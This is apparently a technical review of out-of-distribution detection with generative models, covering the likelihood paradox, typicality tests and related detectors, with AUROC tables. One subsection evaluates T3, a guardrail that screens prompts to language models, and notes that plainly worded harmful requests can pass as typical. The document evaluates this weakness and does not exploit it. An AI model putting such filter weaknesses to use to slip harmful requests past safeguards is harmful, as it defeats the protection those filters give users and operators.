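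For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local dimension by counting how many singular values of the generating map's Jacobian exceed a cutoff, which they set using only training data. This is roughly the number of directions in which a small change in the random code visibly changes the image. Their detector flags an input if either its likelihood or its local dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, adding the dimension threshold raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936, and for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST it raised the AUROC from 0.073 to 0.951. Diffusion models, which generate much better images, show the same reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the dimension threshold raised their AUROC from 0.064 to 0.944. CelebA faces remained hard, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for both types of model.

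These figures are somewhat optimistic. The false alarm rate determines a single threshold, but this detector has two, and many pairs give the same rate. Kamkari and colleagues compute the area under the curve of the best pair at each rate, and finding that pair requires outliers. Without them, someone building a detector would have to decide how to divide the false alarms between low likelihood and low dimension, just as they would have to choose between flagging low and high values of $x$ in the $2x$ example. Their curve also can't fall below that of the likelihood alone, because one can always set the second threshold so that it flags nothing.

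### Raising entropy with noise

If outliers get high likelihood because their entropy is low, adding noise to them should lower their likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images of house numbers before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of just over 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than three of the 256 levels, raised the AUROC from far below 0.5 to nearly 1. Most people would barely notice this noise, but it moved the SVHN images from mostly above the CIFAR-10 images in likelihood to almost entirely below them.

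A real detector can't add noise only to the outliers, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method therefore adds noise to every input, and adds more to inputs that look less familiar. It computes features with a network trained on ImageNet, finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the input's features and those of any training image, and adds noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The flow then scores the noisy image as usual. In a variant, the flow receives only the noise. The table compares both with the plain likelihood of a third type of flow (ResFlow) and with $\lambda$ used directly as the score.

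| In-distribution and outliers | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The experiment supports the entropy account because the flow ranks pure noise by its amount, even with no image present. The method is less convincing as a detector. The similarity score alone does at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested, so the detection comes mostly from the ImageNet features and the flow adds little. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat similarity alone on these benchmarks, but they do show a gain when similarity is less accurate. With simulated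 similarities that reach an AUROC of about 0.76 alone, the combination reaches 0.78 to 0.82.

The plain likelihood column also contains a surprise. ResFlow does not reverse Fashion-MNIST and MNIST at all, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues measured 0.133 for Glow on that pair. (Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times, so the inputs differ as well as the flow.)

### Tables of data rarely show the reversal

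Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried two physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, training on one class and treating the other as outliers. The in-distribution class had the higher average likelihood every time, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended this to all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard benchmark. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal data and compared its likelihood with 13 other anomaly detectors. The flow had the best mean AUROC, 0.8575 against 0.8363 for the runner-up, and the best average rank, 3.74 against 5.04. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, a set of yeast measurements, where it was 0.465.

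One configuration per method was chosen by its mean AUROC over the same 47 datasets. Real anomalies therefore influenced every method's settings, and a user without anomalies to tune on should expect an AUROC somewhat below 0.8575.

A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard, so Kim and colleagues also define a "counterintuitive" failure. A likelihood detector fails this way if more than a fraction $\beta$ of the comparison detectors beat it, and every one that beats it does so by more than $\gamma$. No tabular dataset met this definition at any of the values they tried, with $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6. On Yeast, for example, only 7 of the 13 detectors beat the flow, and the smallest margin was 0.0002.

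The verdict depends on which detectors are in the pool, as they acknowledge. Using the smallest margin makes this worse, since one mediocre detector can keep a model's failure from counting as counterintuitive. Their example of a clear failure is Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.064 against more than 0.90 for good detectors. If the pool also included PixelCNN++, whose likelihood scored 0.07 in the experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the smallest margin would drop to about 0.01, and Glow's failure would no longer count as counterintuitive.

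The tabular result holds despite this objection. Kim and colleagues still found no failure when they repeated the analysis with only the simple detectors in the pool, with only the deep ones, and with the mean or the largest margin in place of the smallest. The largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any dataset was 0.166. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, and that count doesn't depend on which detectors are in the pool.

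They attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension, as in the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 0.9. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, they reduced the images to roughly independent components and trained a flow on those. The AUROC was 0.08 with 1,024 components and 0.35 with 30, so reducing the dimension weakened the reversal but did not remove it. With the datasets swapped, where likelihood works, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86.

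Another proposed explanation is that columns in a table are less redundant than pixels. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in about 11 directions out of 3,072, while a table of gamma-ray telescope data varies in 7 out of 10. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow did not finish in the top two, 82% had an intrinsic dimension below half the number of columns. This figure would be more informative alongside the share for the other 19 datasets, because many tables may have some redundancy whether or not the flow does well on them.

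## Typical sets and typicality tests

If a generative model assigns higher likelihood to unrelated images than to its own training images, the obvious fix is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Typicality tests do this because a high-dimensional distribution can have its highest density in a region where samples almost never fall.

### Why the densest point is not typical

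The typical set of $P$ contains the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy $H(P)$:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(P)\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. For a batch of inputs, the average of $-\log p$ over the batch takes the place of the single value.

Let $P$ be $N(0,I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image. The log density at $x$ is $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and the entropy is $\tfrac d2\log 2\pi + \tfrac d2$, so the condition becomes

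$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,\|x\|^2 - 3072\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The squared length of a sample from a 3,072-dimensional standard normal distribution has mean 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly every sample lies close to a sphere of radius 55.4. The density is highest at the origin, where the log density is 1,536 nats, or 39 standard deviations, above its average. Yet the probability that a sample's squared length is less than half the mean is below $10^{-128}$.

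The reason is that the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$ with distance $r$ from the origin, but the volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{3071}$. Their product peaks at $r \approx 55.4$ and is negligible near the origin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. They conjecture that the same thing happens in deep generative models, because they never saw their Fashion-MNIST model generate an all-black image, even though the model assigns that image a high density.

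### The test, step by step

Nalisnick and colleagues turn the definition into a test of whether a batch of $M$ inputs came from the trained model:

1. Compute the average of $-\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training images. This estimates the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of size $M$, with replacement, from held-out in-distribution images. For each batch, record the distance between its average and the training average.
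3. Take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold. (With only 50 distances, that is practically the largest one.)
4. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

Estimating the entropy from the model's own samples is closer to the definition, but it worked worse. With a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST and batches of 25 NotMNIST images (letters in various fonts), the test flagged every batch when the entropy was estimated from training data and none when it was estimated from samples.

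The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. On in-distribution batches, it raised false alarms at most 5% of the time.

| Model and training set | Outliers | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
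| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because the average of $M$ log densities has a standard deviation $\sqrt{M}$ times smaller than that of a single log density, while the gap between the two population means stays the same. A gap of half a standard deviation is too small to classify one input reliably, but it becomes 2.5 standard deviations when averaging over 25 inputs.

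Larger batches don't help the typicality test when the model gives both datasets the same likelihoods. The PixelCNN gave Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST almost identical likelihoods, so the test was no better with batches of 25 images than with batches of 2. A kernel test, which compares batches by the similarity between pairs of inputs, flagged every batch of ten NotMNIST images using gradients of the model's likelihood with respect to the pixels. But it flagged only 27% of MNIST batches of that size, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

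The test also failed in two cases with Glow. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. When it was trained on CelebA faces, the average log-likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images and pass the faces.

### One input at a time

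For a single input, the score is the distance of its log-likelihood from the mean. Results are available for three kinds of model. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) uses Glow. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses PixelCNN++ and measures distance from the median instead. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous normalizing flow, which turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity field. Each cell gives the AUROC of plain likelihood, then that of typicality.

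| In-distribution and outliers | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.06, 0.87 | 0.16, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.91, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.50, 0.42 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.40, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.73, 0.69 |

Typicality corrects the reversal in all three models, though its AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 is well short of the perfect detection of batches. Where likelihood already worked, typicality usually does a little worse, because some of its allowed false alarms go to unusually high likelihoods. Suppose the log densities of inliers and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, with the outliers' average two standard deviations below the inliers'. At a 5% false alarm rate, flagging only low values catches 64% of the outliers, and flagging both ends catches 52%. If the outliers' average is instead two standard deviations above, flagging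 only low values catches 0.01% and flagging both ends still catches 52%. This is the same trade-off as in the $2x$ example.

Typicality does worse than chance in the 0.42 case, so that result needs a different explanation. The typical set is guaranteed to hold nearly all the probability only for large batches of independent inputs. For single inputs, the guarantee requires some further property, such as the independent coordinates of the Gaussian, and Wang and colleagues point out that no known result of this kind covers natural images.

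If log density doesn't concentrate around its average, the typical set can contain almost none of $P$'s samples. Suppose half of $P$'s samples come from $N(0,I)$ and half from $N(0,4I)$ in 3,072 dimensions. The log densities of the two halves differ by about 2,129 nats, so the average is about 1,065 nats from practically every sample. Outliers from $N(0,1.69I)$ have log densities close to that average. The typicality test therefore ranks them as more typical than $P$'s own samples, and its AUROC is practically zero.

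CIFAR-10 seems to be a mild case of this. Bomatter and colleagues note that in their comparison with SVHN, the images with the highest and the lowest likelihoods both came from CIFAR-10. The highest were simple pictures with constant backgrounds, and the typicality test ranked them as the most anomalous, even though they were in-distribution. The test does worse than chance when the outliers' likelihoods cluster near the middle of the wide range that CIFAR-10 covers.

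### An outlier with exactly average log density

In the earlier example, where $P$ is $N(0,I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ has a squared length of exactly 3,072, so its log density equals the average for samples from $P$. A density threshold that accepts most of $P$ also accepts this vector, and the typicality test gives it the best possible score.

A list of 3,072 ones clearly does not look like independent normal draws. One simple check is to average the products of adjacent coordinates. For samples from $P$, this average is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the all-ones vector's average of 1 is about 55 standard deviations away.

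Wang and colleagues built a detector from this kind of check. Pixels are strongly correlated even in photographs from $P$, so the detector first removes the correlations that are normal under $P$. It does this by taking the prediction errors of an autoregressive model trained on $P$, scaled to unit variance, as a sequence $T_1, \dots, T_d$. If the model is right and the image comes from $P$, this sequence is white noise, so its terms are uncorrelated. Images from other distributions should leave visible structure in the errors. For example, the errors of a model trained on CIFAR-10 still show the face when the image is a photograph of one.

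The detector then estimates the autocorrelation $\hat\rho_l$, the average product of terms $l$ places apart, and adds up the squares:

$$Q_{BP} = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

Under white noise, each term $d\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$ averages about 1. For images, Wang and colleagues keep only lags that are multiples of 96, because a step of 96 values in a 32-pixel-wide colour image reaches the same colour channel of the pixel below. With a maximum lag of 1,200 this leaves 12 lags, so the sum should be about 12. For the all-ones vector it is 36,864. In a random version of that example, they draw a point from a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ and repeat its two coordinates 1,536 times. The squared length is again exactly 3,072, but the outlier can be detected from its correlation at lag 2.

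They tested the method on six pairs of image sets, with CIFAR-10, CelebA and TinyImageNet as in-distribution data. With PixelCNN++ or a similar model making the predictions, the white-noise test beat single-input typicality on five of the six. AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA and from 0.69 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but fell from 0.93 to 0.62 on TinyImageNet against SVHN. A plain linear predictor did about as well, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 on five pairs, so correlations between pixels are enough to separate these benchmark sets, without any grasp of what the pictures show. On a subset of CIFAR-100 without vehicles or animals other than insects, the same two versions of the test reached only 0.58 and 0.60.

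The linear predictor amounts to fitting a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, and its plain likelihood ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.02. Just and Ghosal reported an AUROC of 1.0 for a full-covariance Gaussian on the same pair. Both results can't hold for the same model and inputs. The most likely cause is a difference in preprocessing or covariance estimation, so each number is weak evidence about Gaussians in general.

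The correlation check also misses some outliers. Rotating the space leaves $N(0,I)$ unchanged but can move the all-ones vector to any other point on the same sphere, including one that looks like ordinary noise. The check singles out the all-ones vector because it assumes that neighbouring coordinates of an outlier resemble each other. That assumption is sensible for images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of vertical lags reflects prior knowledge about outliers.

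### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log density of the noise vector and a volume term. An outlier can have a log-likelihood close to the in-distribution average because one term is unusually high and the other unusually low. Morningstar and colleagues found this with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The log-likelihoods of the two image sets overlap, and the typicality test has an AUROC of about 0.63, but the sets separate when the two terms are plotted on different axes.

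The density of states estimator (DoSE) measures several statistics of each image. For Glow, these are the likelihood and its two parts. DoSE fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic over the training images and scores a new image by the sum of the three log densities. This sum treats the statistics as independent, so a second version instead fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training images in all three statistics jointly. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts a system's configurations at a given energy.

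| Outliers (Glow trained on CIFAR-10) | Typicality | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |

For the CelebA model against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 0.86 with separate densities and 0.95 with the joint boundary.

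DoSE also handles the two-part mixture above, since it would learn that log densities cluster around two values and flag the empty middle. It catches the all-ones vector only if its statistics include one that reveals it, such as the largest coordinate. The largest of 3,072 standard normal draws is usually about 3.5, and the chance that none exceeds 1 is about $10^{-230}$. But choosing which statistics to include raises the same problem of specifying what outliers look like. Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound meant to rank candidate statistics using in-distribution data alone, found that several were indistinguishable by it, and decided to use all of them.

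Fitting a density to a statistic and flagging inputs where that density is low is also a likelihood-ratio test, against outliers whose statistic is uniformly distributed and which otherwise look like $P$. Ordinary density thresholding makes the same uniformity assumption, but about 3,072 numbers instead of three. Using three is an improvement because reasonable choices of coordinates mostly agree in three dimensions.

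The gains have not fully held up in a different model. Bomatter and colleagues trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.80 for DoSE against SVHN but only 0.43 against CelebA. Part of the gap may come from image resizing. They cite another detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match, which blurs them. Its AUROC was 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images.

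### Testing the noise behind a single image

Bomatter and colleagues propose a way to get many observations from one input. They run a continuous flow backwards to turn an image into a noise vector $z$ of the same length. If the flow is exact and the image comes from $P$, then $z$ is a draw from $N(0,I)$, so its 3,072 coordinates are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. That sample is large enough for a classical goodness-of-fit test.

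SITN uses two such tests on the flow's latent vector $z$. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, is computed from the sorted coordinates of $z$ and measures how far their distribution departs from a standard normal. The second is the standard deviation of the power of $z$ across frequencies, divided by the mean power. This ratio is 1 for white noise and higher for regular patterns. The all-ones vector, for example, has all its power at frequency zero and scores about 55. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher rank as the outlier score. Because the threshold comes from in-distribution images, the false alarm rate stays controlled even if the flow is inaccurate.

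| In-distribution and outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 19 ways, SITN averaged 0.85 and typicality 0.69, but SITN did worse on altered contrast, with 0.60 against 0.69. Its known weakness is images with large constant backgrounds, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise even when they belong to CIFAR-10.

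SITN assumes that the network maps outliers to noise vectors that look irregular coordinate by coordinate. Applying the same rotation to every noise vector gives another flow with exactly the same likelihood for every image, so typicality scores don't change, but the Anderson–Darling statistic can change completely. The test could therefore fail to detect the same house numbers even with an exact flow. SITN works because trained networks happen to satisfy its assumption, and checking that they do requires real outliers.

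### Typicality as a guardrail for language models

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text with a guardrail called T3. A guardrail is a filter that screens what users send to a language model and what the model returns. Most guardrails are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, but T3 is trained only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them, and flags whatever differs from them.

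Despite its title, T3 uses text embeddings rather than a likelihood. Three existing embedding models each turn a text into a vector, and T3 computes four measures of where each vector lies relative to the vectors of safe prompts, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any of them. T3 then fits a density or a one-class boundary to the resulting twelve numbers, which makes it a close relative of DoSE.

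On six sets of toxic and hateful text, the boundary version reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. On one of them, OffensEval, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the offensive texts. Ganguly and colleagues advertise this as a 37-fold reduction from the 75.2% flagged by a guardrail called DuoGuard. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, flagged 51.7% in their results, so the reduction relative to it is about 26-fold, which is still very large.

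The choice of safe texts probably inflates these scores. The safe prompts are instructions and questions to an assistant, whereas the toxic texts come largely from social media, so a detector can do well by telling the two kinds of writing apart. Scores vary much more when the harmful texts are also requests to an assistant. T3 scored 0.96 on AdvBench, 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.76 on MaliciousInstruct, but only 0.61 on BeaverTails, where DuoGuard scored 0.85. A harmful request in plain, polite English can be typical. The guardrail's premise that attacks must deviate from ordinary language is a claim about the outlier distribution, and it holds better for some attacks than for others.

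### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Zhang and colleagues object that there is no particular reason to accept the typical set rather than some other region. Their example is a long string of independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 75%. With 100 bits, the most probable string is all ones, with probability $3\times10^{-13}$. Any particular string with 75 ones is $3^{25} \approx 8\times10^{11}$ times less probable, but there are so many such strings that together they account for 9% of the probability. The typical set contains the strings with about 75 ones and excludes the all-ones string.

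Suppose we replace one string with 75 ones in the set with the all-ones string. The new set is the same size and has a slightly higher probability. If a set qualifies as "in-distribution" by being small and probable, the new set qualifies better. Under this definition, the all-ones string is normal and an arbitrary string with 75 ones is an outlier.

The best reply is that people have reasons to worry about the all-ones string and none to worry about the other one. Flagging either string adds almost no false alarms. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector should flag the all-ones string first if outliers produce it more than $8\times10^{11}$ times as often as the other string. Suppose the bits come from a sensor that, when faulty, sticks at 1 one time in a thousand and otherwise emits random bits. The faulty sensor then produces the all-ones string about $10^{27}$ times as often as the other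 one. If faults produced only random bits, the two strings would be equally common among outliers, and the detector should first flag the one that is less probable in-distribution. So the typical set is a defensible choice for someone who expects stuck sensors or blank images, but Zhang and colleagues are right that its size and probability alone don't justify it.

Another of their remarks is wrong as it stands. They say that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever log density is no better than chance, because subtracting a constant only shifts and scales the scores. But the test also takes an absolute value, which folds the scale at the average. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair is already a counterexample, with AUROCs of 0.06 for likelihood and 0.87 for typicality under Glow. Even an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for log density doesn't settle the matter. Suppose log density follows a bell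 curve with the same centre under $P$ and $Q$, but with twice the standard deviation under $Q$. Log density then has an AUROC of 0.5, and typicality has

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.70.$$

Halving the standard deviation under $Q$ lowers typicality to 0.30. The test is certain to be unable to distinguish $Q$ from $P$ when log density has the same *distribution* under both. This is true of the two-dimensional examples $Q$ and $R$.

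### Outliers that suit a typicality test

Any score is optimal against some outlier distribution, and for typicality one can write it down. Ranking inputs by $|\log p(x) + H(P)|$ is the likelihood-ratio test against

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{|\log p(x) + H(P)|} = \begin{cases} e^{-H(P)} & \text{where } \log p(x) \text{ is below its average,}\\[2pt] p(x)^2\, e^{H(P)} & \text{where it is above.}\end{cases}$$

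In the low-density region these outliers are uniform, as in ordinary density thresholding. In the high-density region their density is proportional to $p^2$, which is more concentrated than $P$ around the densest points. For $N(0,I)$, this part has the shape of a Gaussian with half the variance. Other outlier distributions give the same ranking, but under all of them outliers become more common relative to samples from $P$ as log density moves away from its average, by the same amount in both directions. This symmetry is also an assumption, because nothing about $P$ implies that inputs 100 nats above the average log density are as suspicious as inputs 100 nats below it.

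Blank images, static and house numbers scored by a CIFAR-10 model fit this description reasonably well, but faces scored by the continuous flow do not. Because the description depends on density, it also changes with the coordinates. On the drilled plate, for example, every hole is exactly typical for the inspector who records the squared distance.

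## Is the model wrong, or the question?

There are two competing explanations for the reversed likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to estimation error in the model. They argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number, so its density there is zero and a perfect model would flag every SVHN image. On the typical-set account, the model may be right, because the true density could also be high on house numbers, in a region so small that samples never land in it. Le Lan and Dinh also hold that the failure would occur even with a perfect density model, but they attribute it to the arbitrary choice of coordinates. The dispute is still open; Bomatter and colleagues presented both explanations in 2026.

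If the models are wrong, better ones might detect house numbers by likelihood alone. But if house numbers also have the highest likelihood under the true density, a better model will reproduce the failure more closely.

Much of Zhang and colleagues' argument is indirect. They assume, as the typical-set account requires, that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap, and derive consequences they find hard to believe.

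### Overlap and perfect detection

The first consequence is their Proposition 2, that every test makes errors with positive probability if $Q$ puts positive probability on the support of $P$. Yet people easily tell house numbers from animals and vehicles.

The proposition is false as stated. The diagonal distribution $R$ lies entirely inside the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian $P$, yet the check for equal coordinates detects it perfectly. Overlapping supports are therefore not enough, and $P$ and $Q$ must share probability mass. If both have densities, the shared mass is

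$$\int \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)\,dx = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. This is also the smallest sum of false alarm rate and miss rate that any test can reach, so perfect detection is impossible exactly when it is positive. The original wording does hold when $P$ and $Q$ both have densities, or when both produce discrete pixel values. It breaks down when one of them lives on a set without volume, as $R$ does. Photographs may be such a case, since Kamkari and colleagues treat each image set as lying on a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

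Even with the right condition, the result does little to weaken the typical-set account, because the shared mass can be tiny. Let the in-distribution data follow $P = N(0,I)$ and the outliers follow $Q = N(0,\tfrac14 I)$ in 3,072 dimensions. Both densities are positive everywhere, so perfect detection is impossible. But a test that flags squared lengths below about 1,420 has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that are both under $10^{-150}$, even though the exact density of $P$ ranks practically every outlier above every in-distribution sample.

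For the same reason, the separability results of Just and Ghosal don't settle the matter. They found a plane that separates all of Fashion-MNIST from all of MNIST. No plane did this for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but a tiny network with three hidden units, using 30 summary numbers per image, correctly classified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that overlap can't explain the reversal and that optimisation is the likelier cause. Their results refute the idea that SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10 in any ordinary sense, but they don't locate the high-density regions of CIFAR-10, because the Gaussian pair above would pass the same kind of test.

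### A wrong model can beat the true one

The second consequence is that, with overlap, a badly estimated model can detect outliers better than the exact density. Zhang and colleagues construct such a model by setting

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad C = \int \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

which works whenever $C$ is finite. Thresholding this model's density is the likelihood-ratio test against $Q$, so no score does better. They add that it does strictly better than the exact density whenever $p_\theta \neq p$, which is slightly too strong. If the outliers have density proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$, then $p_\theta$ is also proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$, a different density that ranks inputs exactly as $p$ does.

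Li and colleagues have a simpler example. In-distribution data come from $N(0,1)$, outliers come from $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$ with an adjustable mean. The correct mean is 0, but the AUROC keeps rising as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity and the model becomes arbitrarily wrong. Most of the gain comes early, and the model's error is easy to compute. The last column of the table below adds outliers on the other side of 0.

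| Model mean $\mu$ | Log-likelihood lost on $P$ (nats) | AUROC, outliers from $N(2,1)$ | AUROC, outliers from $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The wrong model performs better because its error happens to be in the direction away from the outliers. If the outliers were on the other side, the same error would make it perform very badly.

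Zhang and colleagues also produced the effect with neural networks. So that the true density would be known, they used the distribution of a Glow already trained on CIFAR-10 as $P$. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second, smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs. On fresh samples from $P$, the copy needed 3.67 bits per dimension and the true density 3.45, a difference of about 680 bits per image. But with CelebA faces as the outliers, the copy had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. The copy needed more bits per dimension than the true density for both faces and samples from $P$, but the increase was larger for faces.

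The difference is small and comes from a single outlier set, but the argument doesn't depend much on it because the theory already guarantees that such cases exist. The inference drawn from it is weaker. Zhang and colleagues list the result among the "questionable consequences" of assuming overlap, but it would be questionable if density were supposed to be the ideal detector, which proponents of the typical-set view deny.

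### How small an error is enough

The strongest part of the estimation-error account is its explanation of how a model can be badly wrong about house numbers even if it never generates one. This can happen if there are far fewer possible house numbers than possible CIFAR-10 images.

Suppose $P$ is uniform over a million points and $Q$ is uniform over ten thousand other points. Each point of $P$ has probability $10^{-6}$, so its log-likelihood is −13.8155. Now suppose we move 1% of the probability from $P$'s points to $Q$'s points, taking it equally from each of $P$'s points and spreading it evenly over $Q$'s.

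- Each in-distribution point drops to $0.99\times10^{-6}$, and its log-likelihood to −13.8256. The loss is 0.01.
- Each outlier rises from zero to $0.01/10^4 = 10^{-6}$, which is higher than any in-distribution point.

This model has an AUROC of 0, although 99% of what it generates is correct and its held-out likelihood is almost perfect. If $Q$ has only a hundred points, moving 0.01% of the probability onto them is enough. This lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.0001, and the model produces an outlier once in 10,000 samples.

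For images the numbers would be much more extreme. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that smooth images such as SVHN occupy a smaller volume than textured ones, because far more pixel combinations make a texture than a smooth surface. The rough entropy gap estimated earlier, 1.4 bits per dimension, corresponds to a factor of $2^{4300}$ in the number of typical images. If that is anywhere near right, a model could rank every house number above every CIFAR-10 photograph by misplacing less than one part in $10^{1000}$ of its probability, an error that neither generated samples nor held-out likelihood would reveal.

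This makes the account believable but nearly impossible to confirm, because the same arithmetic works if the sliver of probability that the model supposedly misplaces is part of the true distribution. Suppose the process behind CIFAR-10 yields, with probability $10^{-1000}$, a lorry photographed so close that only its painted number fills the frame. The true density could then also be higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, and the dataset would look exactly as it does now. The two accounts differ on whether that sliver is part of the true distribution or an error in the model, and it is too small for anyone to observe.

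We should expect models to err in this direction because maximum likelihood training favours spreading probability too widely. It minimises $D(P\|P_\theta)$, which is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something $P$ can produce, but barely increases if the model puts a little probability where $P$ has none. Zhang and colleagues also suspect the architecture. They cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced the convolutional layers of a Glow model with fully connected ones. The modified model detected outliers better but fitted the training distribution worse.

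### Slight noise on the images

Zhang and colleagues call the assumption of disjoint supports "untestable", and Le Lan and Dinh challenge it directly with their point about noise. If the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, their separation seems a poor basis for a diagnosis.

As a point about supports this is correct, but overlap alone doesn't reverse anything. Put noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 images, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and consider a house number that differs from the nearest image $P$ can produce by 0.1 per pixel value (root mean square). Leaving out a constant common to all inputs, its log density under the noisy $P$ is at most

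$$-\frac{3072 \times 0.1^2}{2\times 0.01^2} = -153{,}600.$$

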